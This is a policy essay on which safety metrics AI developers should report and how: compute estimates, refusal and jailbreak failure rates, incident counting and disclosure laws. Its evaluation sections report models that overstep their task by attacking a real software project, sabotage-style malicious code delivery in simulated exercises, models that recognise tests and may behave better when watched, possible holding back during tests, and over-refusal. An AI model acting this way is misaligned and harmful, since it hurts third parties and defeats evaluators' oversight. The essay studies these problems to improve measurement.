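*AI-Related Risk* (2023), by Mardi Witzel and Niraj Bhargava for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, starts from the existing ESG standards instead. Witzel and Bhargava found that SASB's standard for software companies has metrics for data breaches, police requests for user data and money lost in privacy lawsuits, but none for the accuracy, fairness or explainability of AI. Their eight recommendations include asking the ISSB to add AI to its work and agree on a definition of AI. Under their proposals, each company would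 state whether it develops, buys or hosts AI systems, and light users would report less. They also raise the possibility of treating AI developers as a separate industry with its own SASB standard.

That last idea would suit AI well, since SASB's method assumes that companies in an industry share the same problems. But the paper deals only with financial materiality. Its main evidence that AI risk matters to investors is that Google's share price fell 9% in a day in February 2023, a loss of about $100 billion, after its chatbot Bard made a factual error. That error hurt hardly anyone besides Google's shareholders.

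The long list of candidates should include metrics from both sources, along with figures that neither would supply, such as the results of tests of whether a model will help with weapons.

### A procedure for AI

A standards body could go from a long list to a short one in six steps:

1. Name the decision that the figures should inform, and who makes it.
2. Draw up a long list from developers' own measures, existing standards, evaluators' tests and past accidents.
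3. Filter the list.
4. Pilot the survivors on real models.
5. Adopt the ones that work, with a written protocol for each.
6. Set a date on which each metric expires unless the body renews it.

Suppose the metrics are meant to help a safety regulator decide whether to act on a model. For each candidate metric, the body choosing them should write down a result that would change the regulator's decision. If it can't think of one, it should drop that metric before spending money on tests.

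The filter has six criteria. A metric is *valid* if it rises and falls with the danger, *repeatable* if two competent testers get about the same answer, and *comparable* if the same number means the same thing at two companies. It *resists gaming* if a developer cannot easily improve the number without making the model safer. The body should also ask what the metric costs and whether publishing it would help someone do harm. SASB had rough equivalents for most of these criteria but none for the last, because publishing a figure such as a mine's injury rate does not help anyone cause injuries.

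Validity should be the first criterion, because better design cannot make a metric useful if it is unrelated to the danger. If publishing a metric would be dangerous, that is a weaker reason to reject it, since the developer can send the figure to the regulator and publish only a summary.

The table applies the filter to five candidates. The ratings are judgements, and a pilot could change several of them.

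| Candidate | Valid? | Repeatable? | Comparable? | Resists gaming? | Cost | Danger of publication | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Weakly | Yes | Yes, with common counting rules | Partly | Low | Low | Keep as a measure of scale |
| Dangerous-capability results | Yes | Partly | Only with the same tests | Partly | High | High for the details | Keep, publish a summary |
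| Safeguard failure rate | Yes, for misuse | Partly | Only with the same requests | Not if the requests are public | Medium | Medium | Keep, with a second figure |
| Serious incidents | Yes, but late | Partly | Poorly | Partly | Low | Low | Report each one |
| Share of staff working on safety | Poorly | Poorly | Poorly | No | Low | None | Drop |

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and only a capable model can do the worst kinds of damage. But training compute doesn't measure safeguards, and a developer can train a small model on a large one's outputs to get much of its ability with a fraction of the compute. Like SASB's activity metrics, training compute works best for identifying which developers are large enough for the rules to cover and for adjusting other figures for scale.

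*Dangerous-capability results* come from evaluations of whether a model can give real help with, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack. They bear most directly on how bad an accident or misuse could be. But a developer can get a reassuring result by not testing very hard, and the model may hold back during the test. An outside tester with full access would reduce the first problem and perhaps the second. The public could see a broad rating, such as whether the model helps a novice more than a search engine does, while the regulator gets the full results.

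The *safeguard failure rate* is the share of dangerous requests that get past a model's protections, the figure that the hypothetical developers A, B and C had to publish. If the requests are public, a developer can train the model to refuse little besides those, so the tester has to keep them secret and replace them regularly. A model that refuses everything would also score a perfect 0%. SASB's idea of a complete set of metrics supports adding the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, which would reveal this problem. A criminal could use the published rates to find the weakest model, so the regulator could give a developer with a bad result a fixed time to fix it before publishing it, as security researchers often do with software flaws.

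*Serious incidents* are the only candidate that measures harm directly, but counting them is a poor way to compare developers. If incidents happen at random, a developer whose models cause one a year on average has a 37% chance of a year without any, and a developer whose models cause two has a 14% chance. Developers that look harder for incidents will also find more of them. It makes more sense to require a notice of each incident, as American law does for imminent dangers in mines.

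Incidents also need a careful definition. The revised EU standards limit reports of human rights incidents to "substantiated and verified" cases, so companies don't have to publish rumours. The same wording in an AI rule would let a developer delay a report by not finishing its investigation. Developers could instead report suspected incidents to the regulator immediately and to the public once they are confirmed.

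The *share of staff working on safety* would appeal to journalists, but a company can raise it by relabeling jobs. If a company of 4,000 people has 200 safety researchers, or 5%, moving its 200 account-security staff into the safety division doubles the figure without changing anyone's work. Computing power spent on safety research is harder to relabel. Anthropic published its figure for a sample week, though, and a company that does this can pick a flattering week. Even an accurate figure would measure effort rather than results.

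That leaves two kinds of test result, one of them with a companion figure, plus incident notices and training compute as a measure of scale. This list is less than half as long as SASB's average of 13 metrics, and a regulator could read the disclosures from every large developer in one afternoon.

The First Amendment limits what the government can force companies to say, so American legislators also need to consider whether a required metric would survive a legal challenge. On 9 November 2026, a federal appeals court ruled on two California climate laws (Simpson Thacher, 2026). It refused to block a requirement that companies publish emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but it temporarily blocked requirements to report emissions by suppliers and customers and to publish reports on climate-related financial risk. By analogy, requiring developers to publish measured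 results for their own models looks easier to defend than requiring written assessments of catastrophic risk, though no court has yet applied this ruling to AI.

### Piloting, adopting and reviewing

In the pilot, at least two teams should test the same models without seeing each other's results. Suppose one team finds safeguard failure rates of 4% for model A and 6% for model B, while the other finds 9% and 12%. Both teams think A is safer. But if each developer could choose its own tester, B might publish the first team's 6% and A the second team's 9%, which would make B look safer. The metric would still be usable if one team tested every model, or if the protocol fixed the number of attempts and the time allowed. If the teams disagreed about which model was safer, the metric would not be ready.

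A pilot with volunteers will probably miss the worst cases. *Integrating ESG and AI* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) bases its AI indicators for investors on interviews with 28 companies in eight sectors. Of the companies invited, 34% declined, some because they had made little progress with AI and others because the subject was commercially sensitive. The companies that had made the least progress were therefore less likely to shape the indicators. A regulator with the power to require developers to take part in a pilot could avoid this, provided it kept the results confidential.

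An AI body should follow SASB's later practice fairly closely when it adopts metrics. SASB staff researched and drafted each change, the public commented, staff summarised the comments and the board voted. The AI body would also do well to publish why it rejected each candidate metric, or the same proposals will come back every year.

SASB is a worse model for review dates. It started with a three-year cycle for every standard, but its board came to see this as "unnecessarily rigid and arbitrary", according to Hales and Riesenberg, and switched to projects on particular problems. One project listed by SASB (2020) reviewed two metrics for how clothing companies source raw materials, to make them easier to measure and compare. The project system suits an industry that changes slowly, but under it the software standard that SASB issued in 2018 still had no AI metrics when Witzel and Bhargava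 examined it five years later.

AI tests go out of date quickly, either because every model passes or because developers have learned to prepare for them. If a metric expires after, say, 18 months, the body choosing the metrics has to decide again whether to include it. Those who want to keep the metric then have to make the case for it, instead of those who want to drop it. Training compute could have a longer term because analysts need an unbroken data series.

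### Who could do it

Several kinds of organisation could run this procedure, and some have already started on parts of it.

| Body | Who pays | Speed | Main risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | Months for a first list | Ministers, and developers who control access to models |
| European standards committees | Mostly the participants and national standards bodies | Years | Companies that can afford to send the most experts |
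| Industry forums, such as the Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Months | The members themselves |
| New body modelled on accounting | A compulsory fee on developers | Years to set up | Lobbying through the legislature |

Government institutes have the technical staff and can handle secret information about weapons, which matters for dangerous-capability tests. But a new government can change their purpose. In 2025 the United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and added guarding against burdensome foreign regulation to its job. The same year, Britain's institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name and stopped working on bias.

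A joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC is writing technical standards to support the EU's AI Act. It works by consensus, and it missed its original deadline of April 2025. Consensus gives smaller countries and companies a say, but it is too slow for tests that may be out of date within 18 months. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, can move faster because its members already have the data, but they would be choosing the figures by which the public judges them.

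American accountants have faced that conflict before. Until 1973 the large accounting firms dominated the writing of accounting standards, through a process outsiders could not follow. Brookings (2016) describes how a committee led by Francis Wheat exposed this, prompting the creation of the independent Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). Its members must cut their ties with former employers, and a compulsory fee on listed companies has funded the board since 2002. The SEC recognises the board's standards but keeps the power to set its own.

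FASB's formal independence did not fully protect it. In 1993 it proposed requiring companies to count employee stock options as an expense. Technology companies objected, the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution against the plan, and FASB settled for disclosure in a footnote. It did not require companies to record the expense until 2004, after a series of accounting scandals. An AI body that proposed an embarrassing metric would face the same kind of pressure from much richer companies.

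The make-up of a standards body can also change, as SASB's did in 2017. It had planned to give three stakeholder groups equal representation on its standards board, but instead appointed experts without designated seats, moved industry advice into separate groups, and separated fundraising from standard-setting (SASB, 2017). IR Impact's *SASB launches new materiality reporting framework* (2018) reported that SASB was forming an advisory council of up to 150 members, about 60% of them from companies that issue shares. That is reasonable if the companies only advise, because they know best what a metric costs to produce but also have the strongest reasons to exaggerate the cost.

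The accounting model seems the best long-term way to set AI metrics, but SASB took six years to get from its first research to final standards, and AI developers will not wait that long. A legislature could have a government institute issue a provisional list within a year, pilot it on the largest developers, and hand it over on a fixed date to an independent board funded by a levy. The institute would keep running the secret tests. The board would decide which results count, and a developer that disputed a figure would have to argue its case in public.

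## Measuring and reporting the figures

A regulator can use a short list of metrics to compare developers only if they all produce each figure in the same way and publish the test conditions. A report that a model answered 2% of dangerous requests is hard to interpret without knowing which version the testers used, how many times they tried and who marked the answers.

### Training compute

The European Commission (2025) describes two ways to estimate training compute in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models. One starts with the model itself. During training, a computer passes text through the model, measures the error in its predictions and adjusts its *parameters*, the numbers that determine how it responds. For each *token* (a word or part of a word), this takes roughly two operations per parameter on the way forward and four on the way back. The estimate is therefore

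6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

The Commission calculates about 7.5 × 10²² operations for a small language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token, so a developer that counts them all will overstate the number of operations.

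The other method starts with the hardware:

chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation.

*Utilisation* is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the training run achieves. Suppose that developer C, an invented company, trains a model on 50,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, and utilisation is 35%. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is 50,000 × 7,776,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35, or about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

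C can get the number of chips and the dates from its own records, but utilisation is often a guess. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The Commission's examples assume 50%. For C's chips, these assumptions give between 5.8 × 10²⁵ and 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations, so C could be on either side of the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law. C should therefore measure utilisation from its logs and say that it did.

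A chip's peak speed also depends on the precision of its arithmetic. Denain and Wu give one common chip a peak of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and 1.5 × 10¹⁵ in less precise 8-bit arithmetic. The Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of precision, so a developer that switches to 8-bit arithmetic can report about 50% more compute for the same chips and number of days.

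The Commission accepts any method if the provider judges its estimate accurate to within 30%, and it expects the provider to document its assumptions. For C, that margin runs from roughly 1.0 to 1.8 × 10²⁶. The margin matters little for a company far above a threshold, but a company close to one has a strong incentive to choose assumptions that lower its estimate.

Developers also need a common rule on what to count. The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's abilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. It may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any larger model whose outputs it used. The resulting figure covers one model and is a poor guide to the size of the company behind it. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only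 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax.

### What training compute leaves out

For years, training compute was a fair guide to a model's ability because developers improved their models mostly by doing more pre-training. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from a millionfold increase in pre-training. Developers have since turned to reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

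Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that post-training methods such as reinforcement learning let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold and still get the same performance. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it did better on coding and search. The tenfold estimate is rough and based on limited data, but even a much smaller reduction would mean that a model trained with less total compute can be more capable. Developers should therefore report compute for pre-training and post-training separately. This would also make the totals more accurate, because chips achieve lower utilisation in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, so a developer that applies its pre-training utilisation figure to the whole run will overcount operations.

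Distillation, training a model on another model's outputs, creates a bigger loophole. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Under the Commission's rules, a distilled model's compute total excludes its parent's training, so a model could get much of its ability from a run of 10²⁶ operations and report a fiftieth of that. Epoch AI asks whether the parent's compute should count too. Adding it would count the same run again for every descendant, and a company that distils a rival's model wouldn't know the number. Naming the parent in the report is simpler and gives a regulator more information.

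A model can also gain ability after training ends. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how users get more from a model by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers, sometimes with as much compute as a small training run. Test results therefore need to state how much compute the model could use for each answer, because the same model may fail a dangerous task in one minute and complete it in ten hours. *Beyond Training* concludes that training compute works as a first screen but not as the only basis for regulation. Even as a screen, the EU's 2023 threshold needs updating, since tens of models were about to pass it, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

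### Results before and after safeguards

Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add filters to catch what gets through. Evaluators can test a model with or without these safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should report both results. The *post-mitigation* result comes from the version that customers use. The *pre-mitigation* result comes from a version that refuses nothing, and it estimates what a criminal could do with the model if the safeguards failed. This can happen when users find wordings that get past them (*jailbreaks*), customers retrain the model through the developer's own service, or thieves steal it.

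| Before safeguards | After safeguards | What Bowen and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous abilities found | Refuses dangerous requests | Probably safe to sell, and even to publish for download |
| No dangerous abilities found | Answers them | May be safe for now, but the developer needs better safeguards before it releases a stronger model |
| Dangerous abilities | Refuses | May be safe as a restricted online service, if the developer protects it from theft and tampering |
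| Dangerous abilities | Answers | The developer should not deploy it in any form yet |

A company that reports only a high refusal rate could be in the first row or the third, and companies in those two rows need very different security.

Bowen and colleagues tried the scheme on four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated ability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models rarely refused. They then had a language model turn these into open questions and kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70% to 75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but o1 answered only 10% to 15% of the unsafe questions, while GPT-4o answered half. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower on the multiple-choice questions and refused about as often as o1.

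Whether these models counted as dangerous depended on the threshold. If a score of 60% on the chemistry test is too high, o1 and GPT-4o were dangerous, but if scores up to 80% are acceptable, none of the four models was. The refusal figures are also uncertain because they are based on only 39 questions. A rate of 10% is four answers, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 24%.

OpenAI had published both kinds of result for o1, but the other companies in the survey had not. Google tested only the protected version of Gemini 1.5. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version without saying how often it refused. Meta described its weapons tests publicly in a single sentence, without saying which version it had tested. Those reports are old, but they still show why a reporting rule needs precise terms. A rule could require the pre-mitigation version to attempt every request it is able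 to answer, and require the developer to publish how often that version still refused.

A capable model should be tested both for whether it can help with a weapon and for how often it refuses to, because only the two results together show outsiders how much depends on the safeguards holding. Some people object that one good argument for safety should be enough, so there is little point in measuring refusals if the model can't help anyway. This is reasonable for a weak model, and a regulator might excuse small developers from the refusal test. Bowen and colleagues reply that the refusal rate still indicates whether the safeguards will be ready for the next, more capable model.

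Many developers train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, so they may have to build a version that refuses nothing just for the test, and that version would be a target for theft. Bowen and colleagues think that tight access controls can manage this risk. They would let companies publish only whether a model crossed a set threshold and give the full results to a government institute.

### Attempts, effort and graders

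Suppose testers ask developer C's model for help with weapons 300 times and it refuses every time. C can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1%, not that it is zero. A model that failed 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of refusing all 300 requests, and statisticians usually rule out only rates that would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. If criminals sent a million such requests a year, the model could still answer about 10,000 of them.

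If every attempt is clean, the highest rate that testers can't rule out is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean attempts, and 0.01% takes about 30,000. This assumes that the attempts are independent. If C's testers tried 30 requests ten times each, and the model treats a given request much the same way every time, they have run only about 30 independent tests and can rule out only rates above 10%. Attackers also don't choose requests at random. They look for wording that works and share it.

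The failure rate also depends on whether it is counted per attempt or per request. If testers try 100 requests ten times each and get 30 dangerous answers, the model failed in 3% of attempts. If each dangerous answer came from a different request, it also failed on 30% of requests. Both figures are correct, and a developer will prefer the smaller one unless the rule specifies which to publish.

Test results also depend on *elicitation*, the effort that testers put into drawing out what a model can do. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models can tell a test from real use. Questions that brought out this ability in one model could do little better than chance with another, so the researchers had to choose the best questions for each model separately. The same probably applies to tests of weapons knowledge. A developer that spends 1,000 hours on elicitation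 will tend to find more danger than one that spends 40, so a table of scores alone would penalize the more thorough developer. The hours, the tools and any retraining belong next to the score, and the reader should treat the score as a minimum.

Testers then usually have another language model judge whether each answer was dangerous, because there are too many answers for people to read. If this grader misses 20% of dangerous answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, a model with a true failure rate of 30% will have a measured rate of about 25%, which is close enough for most purposes. A model with a true rate of 1% will have a measured rate of 2.8%, and most of the failures counted will be false alarms. Graders therefore need to be more accurate for models that rarely fail. Developers can have people mark a random sample of the same answers and publish how often the people and the grader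 disagreed.

### Models that recognise tests

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Li and colleagues gave 12 models a mixture of test records and real conversations and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The study doesn't establish that models use this ability to behave better during tests.

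The UK's AI Security Institute found stronger grounds for worry in October 2026. In July, during one of its hacking exercises, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project unrelated to the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used 100 simulated hacking exercises to measure how often models would do something similar. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, and three other models did so in 1% to 8%. A later version, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did.

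A developer could truthfully publish that fall from 60% to 0.3% as a two-hundredfold improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues decline to, because the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible test in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs. The fall could reflect better behaviour, better detection of tests, or both.

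The two scores of zero also mean different things. When GPT-5.5 gave up on an attack, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account, while Opus 5.5's reasoning mostly mentioned that the attack was harmful or outside the task. An easier target might have raised GPT-5.5's score, so a table that reports only the zeros would leave out a difference that matters to a regulator.

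Suspicion that a test is simulated can also raise a model's score. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contained statements that the results of its actions were fabricated, and a model that treats its victims as imaginary may do things that it would not do to real ones. Its 32% could therefore overstate the danger. But Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, because models also mistake real situations for simulations. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that in several real incidents Claude had tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

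Asking a model what it would do is no substitute for observing its behavior. The institute replayed the July incident in a simulation and edited the model's notes to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was real. When the testers asked, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, so it would have scored very well on a safety questionnaire. But when they let it carry on with the task, it attacked in every run. Even with a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" in its notes, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

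It also proves little if a model never mentions that it might be in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal workings of six open models and found that all of them distinguish tests from real use, whatever they write. Mythos 5 identified the purpose of the exercises 45% of the time when testers asked afterwards. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety scores become optimistic upper bounds and can mislead unless the report specifies which kind of awareness the testers measured.

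Testers can make the tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a set-up whose records no tested model could reliably tell from real use. Testers will probably need to redo this work for every generation of models, since newer ones are better at spotting tests. Developers can also report a separate rate for the runs in which the model didn't mention a possible test. Suppose that C's model breaks the rules in 8 of 200 simulated tasks, or 4%. If its reasoning mentioned a possible test in 120 of those runs, and it broke no rules in any of them, then the rate in the other 80 was 10%. Those 80 runs may differ from the rest in other ways, and the model may have suspected a test in some of them without writing it down, but 10% is a safer figure to plan around than 4%.

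### Counting incidents

The July events also show how much an incident rate depends on how incidents are counted. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of seven models, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts only its own model's runs and reports such actions in nine of 43. According to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Anthropic also replayed the worst run many times from one point in the record, and Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

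| What the testers counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with any unsanctioned action | 122 runs of seven models | 8% |
| Runs with any unsanctioned action | 43 runs of Mythos 5 | 21% |
| Attempts to deliver malicious code | Runs of Mythos 5 in 100 simulated exercises | 60% |
| Launches of the attack | Replays of Mythos 5 from one point | 83% |

These figures are all correct. The 8% covers the institute's testing that week, and the 83% covers one model when it was most likely to misbehave. None of them measures customers' experience, because the institute tests with open internet access and some safety filters off, as UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains.

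An incident figure needs a definition of which events count. In simulated exercises, Järviniemi and colleagues sorted models' conduct into five stages, from investigating an outsider to trying to deliver malicious code. Most models often reached the first stage, which harms nobody, so a definition broad enough to include it would have made them look alike.

The figure also needs a denominator, such as requests answered or hours of unsupervised work. If C records six incidents in one year and 15 in the next, while its customers' requests grow from two billion to ten billion, the count more than doubles but the rate halves, from 3 per billion to 1.5. Requests are a poor denominator for models that work alone for days, because one request can set off thousands of actions. Hours of work may be better for those models.

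A rising count can also mean that the company is looking harder. If C caught 20% of its incidents in the first year and 60% in the second, the true number fell from 30 to 25 while the reported number rose from 6 to 15. Nobody knows those percentages exactly, but C can describe how it searched. After the July incident the institute scanned around 40,000 records of old tests, and any further cases it finds there will reflect its scanning more than a change in the models. A regulator that treats every rise as bad news will discourage companies from looking.

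Severity is harder to measure. The July attack did no known harm because the software's maintainer rejected the malicious code, so it scores zero on a scale of actual damage, the same as a chatbot's rude joke. If it had succeeded, it could have planted malware on other people's computers. Each incident should therefore get two grades, one for the harm that happened and one for the harm that would have followed if the last defence had failed. The second grade takes judgement, and a company will be tempted to set it low. The report should therefore name the last defence, since an attack stopped only because a volunteer noticed it is more worrying than one blocked by two independent filters.

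### Models at work inside the company

Developers use their best models themselves, sometimes months before selling them, to write code and run experiments. Customers can't test these models, and a fault in one of them could spread to its successors. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes what companies should report about them. Its definition covers any model that does privileged work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core systems, even if customers can use it too. A definition limited to unreleased models would let a company avoid reporting on a model by putting it on sale.

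They sort the proposed disclosures into four groups: what the models can do, how the company uses them, what safety measures apply and who governs it all. The full list includes the share of the company's internal computing that goes to these models, how long they work without human steering, and whether anyone has tried to make a model fool its monitors. Of everything on the list, Charnock and colleagues would put four items first:

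- which worrying behaviours the company watches for, and what it plans to do about them
- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models
- which safety measures are in place
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

Only the last of these is a number, and it is easy to inflate. If models propose 10,000 changes and people review 7,000, the share is 70%, but the company could raise it to 90% by having people spend only ten seconds on each change. The share also counts a corrected spelling mistake the same as a new training method. So the question about reviewing methods matters, and reporting separately on the changes that affect safety training would help.

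The other three items would be descriptions. They would still be useful because an outsider who learns that an internal model is far ahead at hacking can ask who has access to it. The public would see summaries, and regulators or trusted evaluators would see the details. Publishing more could help thieves and rivals. Charnock and colleagues add that if one company were known to be moving much of its computing to internal research, others might do the same. They suggest a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, because internal models can change at any time without a launch.

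Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders can hardly check such a report without access to the models. They think companies have little incentive to mislead, because the reports leave a written record. That seems optimistic, because a written record deters companies only if someone later finds out that it was false, and with internal models, often nobody outside the company would.

### A one-page report for developer C

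C's hypothetical report uses the examples above and keeps the 30% from the original comparison of the three developers. That figure comes from a mixed set of requests, including fraud and malware. The testers tried weapons requests separately, and C's filters are much stricter on those. The caveats take up more room than the results, so a newspaper will probably print the middle column alone. C should have to publish each caveat in the same table as its figure, not in an appendix.

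| Figure | Result | Caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations | Hardware method, with utilisation of 35% from C's logs. Accurate to within 30%. Leaves out the training of a larger model that wrote some of the data. |
| Help with weapons, before safeguards | Helps a novice more than a search engine does | A minimum. Testers spent 400 hours and could retrain the model. The regulator has the details. |
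| Help with weapons, after safeguards | 0 answers in 300 attempts | The true rate could still be about 1%, or higher for a wording that nobody tried. |
| Dangerous requests answered, after safeguards | 30% (180 of 600) | One attempt each. Chance alone could account for anything from 26% to 34%. With ten attempts each, the model answered 52%. People re-marked 100 answers and disagreed with the grader on four. |
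| Harmless requests refused | 4% (40 of 1,000) | Requests resemble those of C's business customers, not the general public. |
| Rule-breaking in simulated tasks | 4% (8 of 200) | 10% in the 80 runs where the model's reasoning did not mention a possible test. |
| Incidents this year | 15, of which 13 were near misses and 2 caused limited harm | Up from 6, but down from 3 to 1.5 per billion requests. C searched its logs more thoroughly this year. |
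| Models at work inside C | Better at hacking than the model on sale. People reviewed 70% of changes to the training process. | Counts small and large changes alike. Nobody outside C has checked either statement. |

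## What AI laws require developers to report

No AI law yet requires developers to publish a page of figures like C's. The laws in force or about to take effect mostly require developers to describe their safety practices in their own words.

Four sets of rules matter most. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect in January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect the same month, though many of its duties start only in 2028, according to National Law Review. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet its broadly worded duties. Most large Western developers signed the code, but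 Meta refused.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and finds the same four duties in all of them. Developers are to write a safety framework (a document on how they manage severe risks), assess the risks, reduce them and publish the framework. The rules differ more on which companies they cover and what counts as a risk.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Act and code |
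|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025 |
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵, or chosen by the European AI Office |
| Revenue for full duties | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No threshold |
| Public | Framework and a report on each new model | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data; summaries of the framework and model report where needed to manage risk |
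| For officials | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Incident reports; ownership details | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use; ownership details | Full framework and model report; incident reports; technical records on request |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

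### Which developers the laws cover

All three state laws apply to *frontier developers*, companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that this threshold matches the one in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023. California and Illinois count the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They exclude specialised models, such as those trained only on DNA sequences, for which Biden's order set a threshold a thousand times lower.

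Most of the duties in California's law apply to a frontier developer only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Suppose C, which trained its model with 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, had $450 million in revenue. It would have to report critical incidents and publish seven simple facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. With $550 million, C would also have to publish a safety framework and summarise its risk assessments, though its model would be no more dangerous. The revenue test spares small companies paperwork, but a start-up with rich investors and few customers can train a model as large as C's. The California Legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies might pose a catastrophic risk in future.

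The EU has no revenue test, and its compute threshold is a tenth of the states'. Using Epoch AI's May 2026 estimates, CSIS counts three models above 10²⁶ operations and around fifteen more above 10²⁵, so the EU's top tier covers about six times as many models. CSIS infers that the states' full duties would reach only xAI and OpenAI. This is probably an undercount, because Anthropic has published a framework to comply with SB 53, and Epoch AI can list only models it has enough information to estimate compute for.

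A company's duties depend on its training compute, but none of the state laws requires it to publish that figure, so outsiders can't tell which duties apply. California has told its Department of Technology to recommend better definitions every year and to prefer ones that outsiders can verify. Illinois will publish a list of the large developers that have registered with the state, so outsiders will be able to see if a name is missing.

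None of the three state laws closes the distillation loophole either. An early version of the New York bill covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, but legislators removed that provision. A pending Michigan bill would cover a model that cost over $5 million if its developer has spent over $100 million on models in the past year. The EU's approach is more flexible because the European AI Office can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk.

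### What developers have to publish

A large developer's framework in California must cover ten topics, including cybersecurity, the use of outside evaluators and the risks of using its own models internally. The developer has to describe how it "approaches" each one. For example, the law requires thresholds for deciding when a model could cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't set them. One developer could comply by drawing the line where a model helps a novice more than a search engine does, and another by drawing it where a novice could build a weapon with no help beyond the model.

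When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. The law doesn't prescribe a test, a number of attempts or a comparison of results before and after safeguards. New York's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

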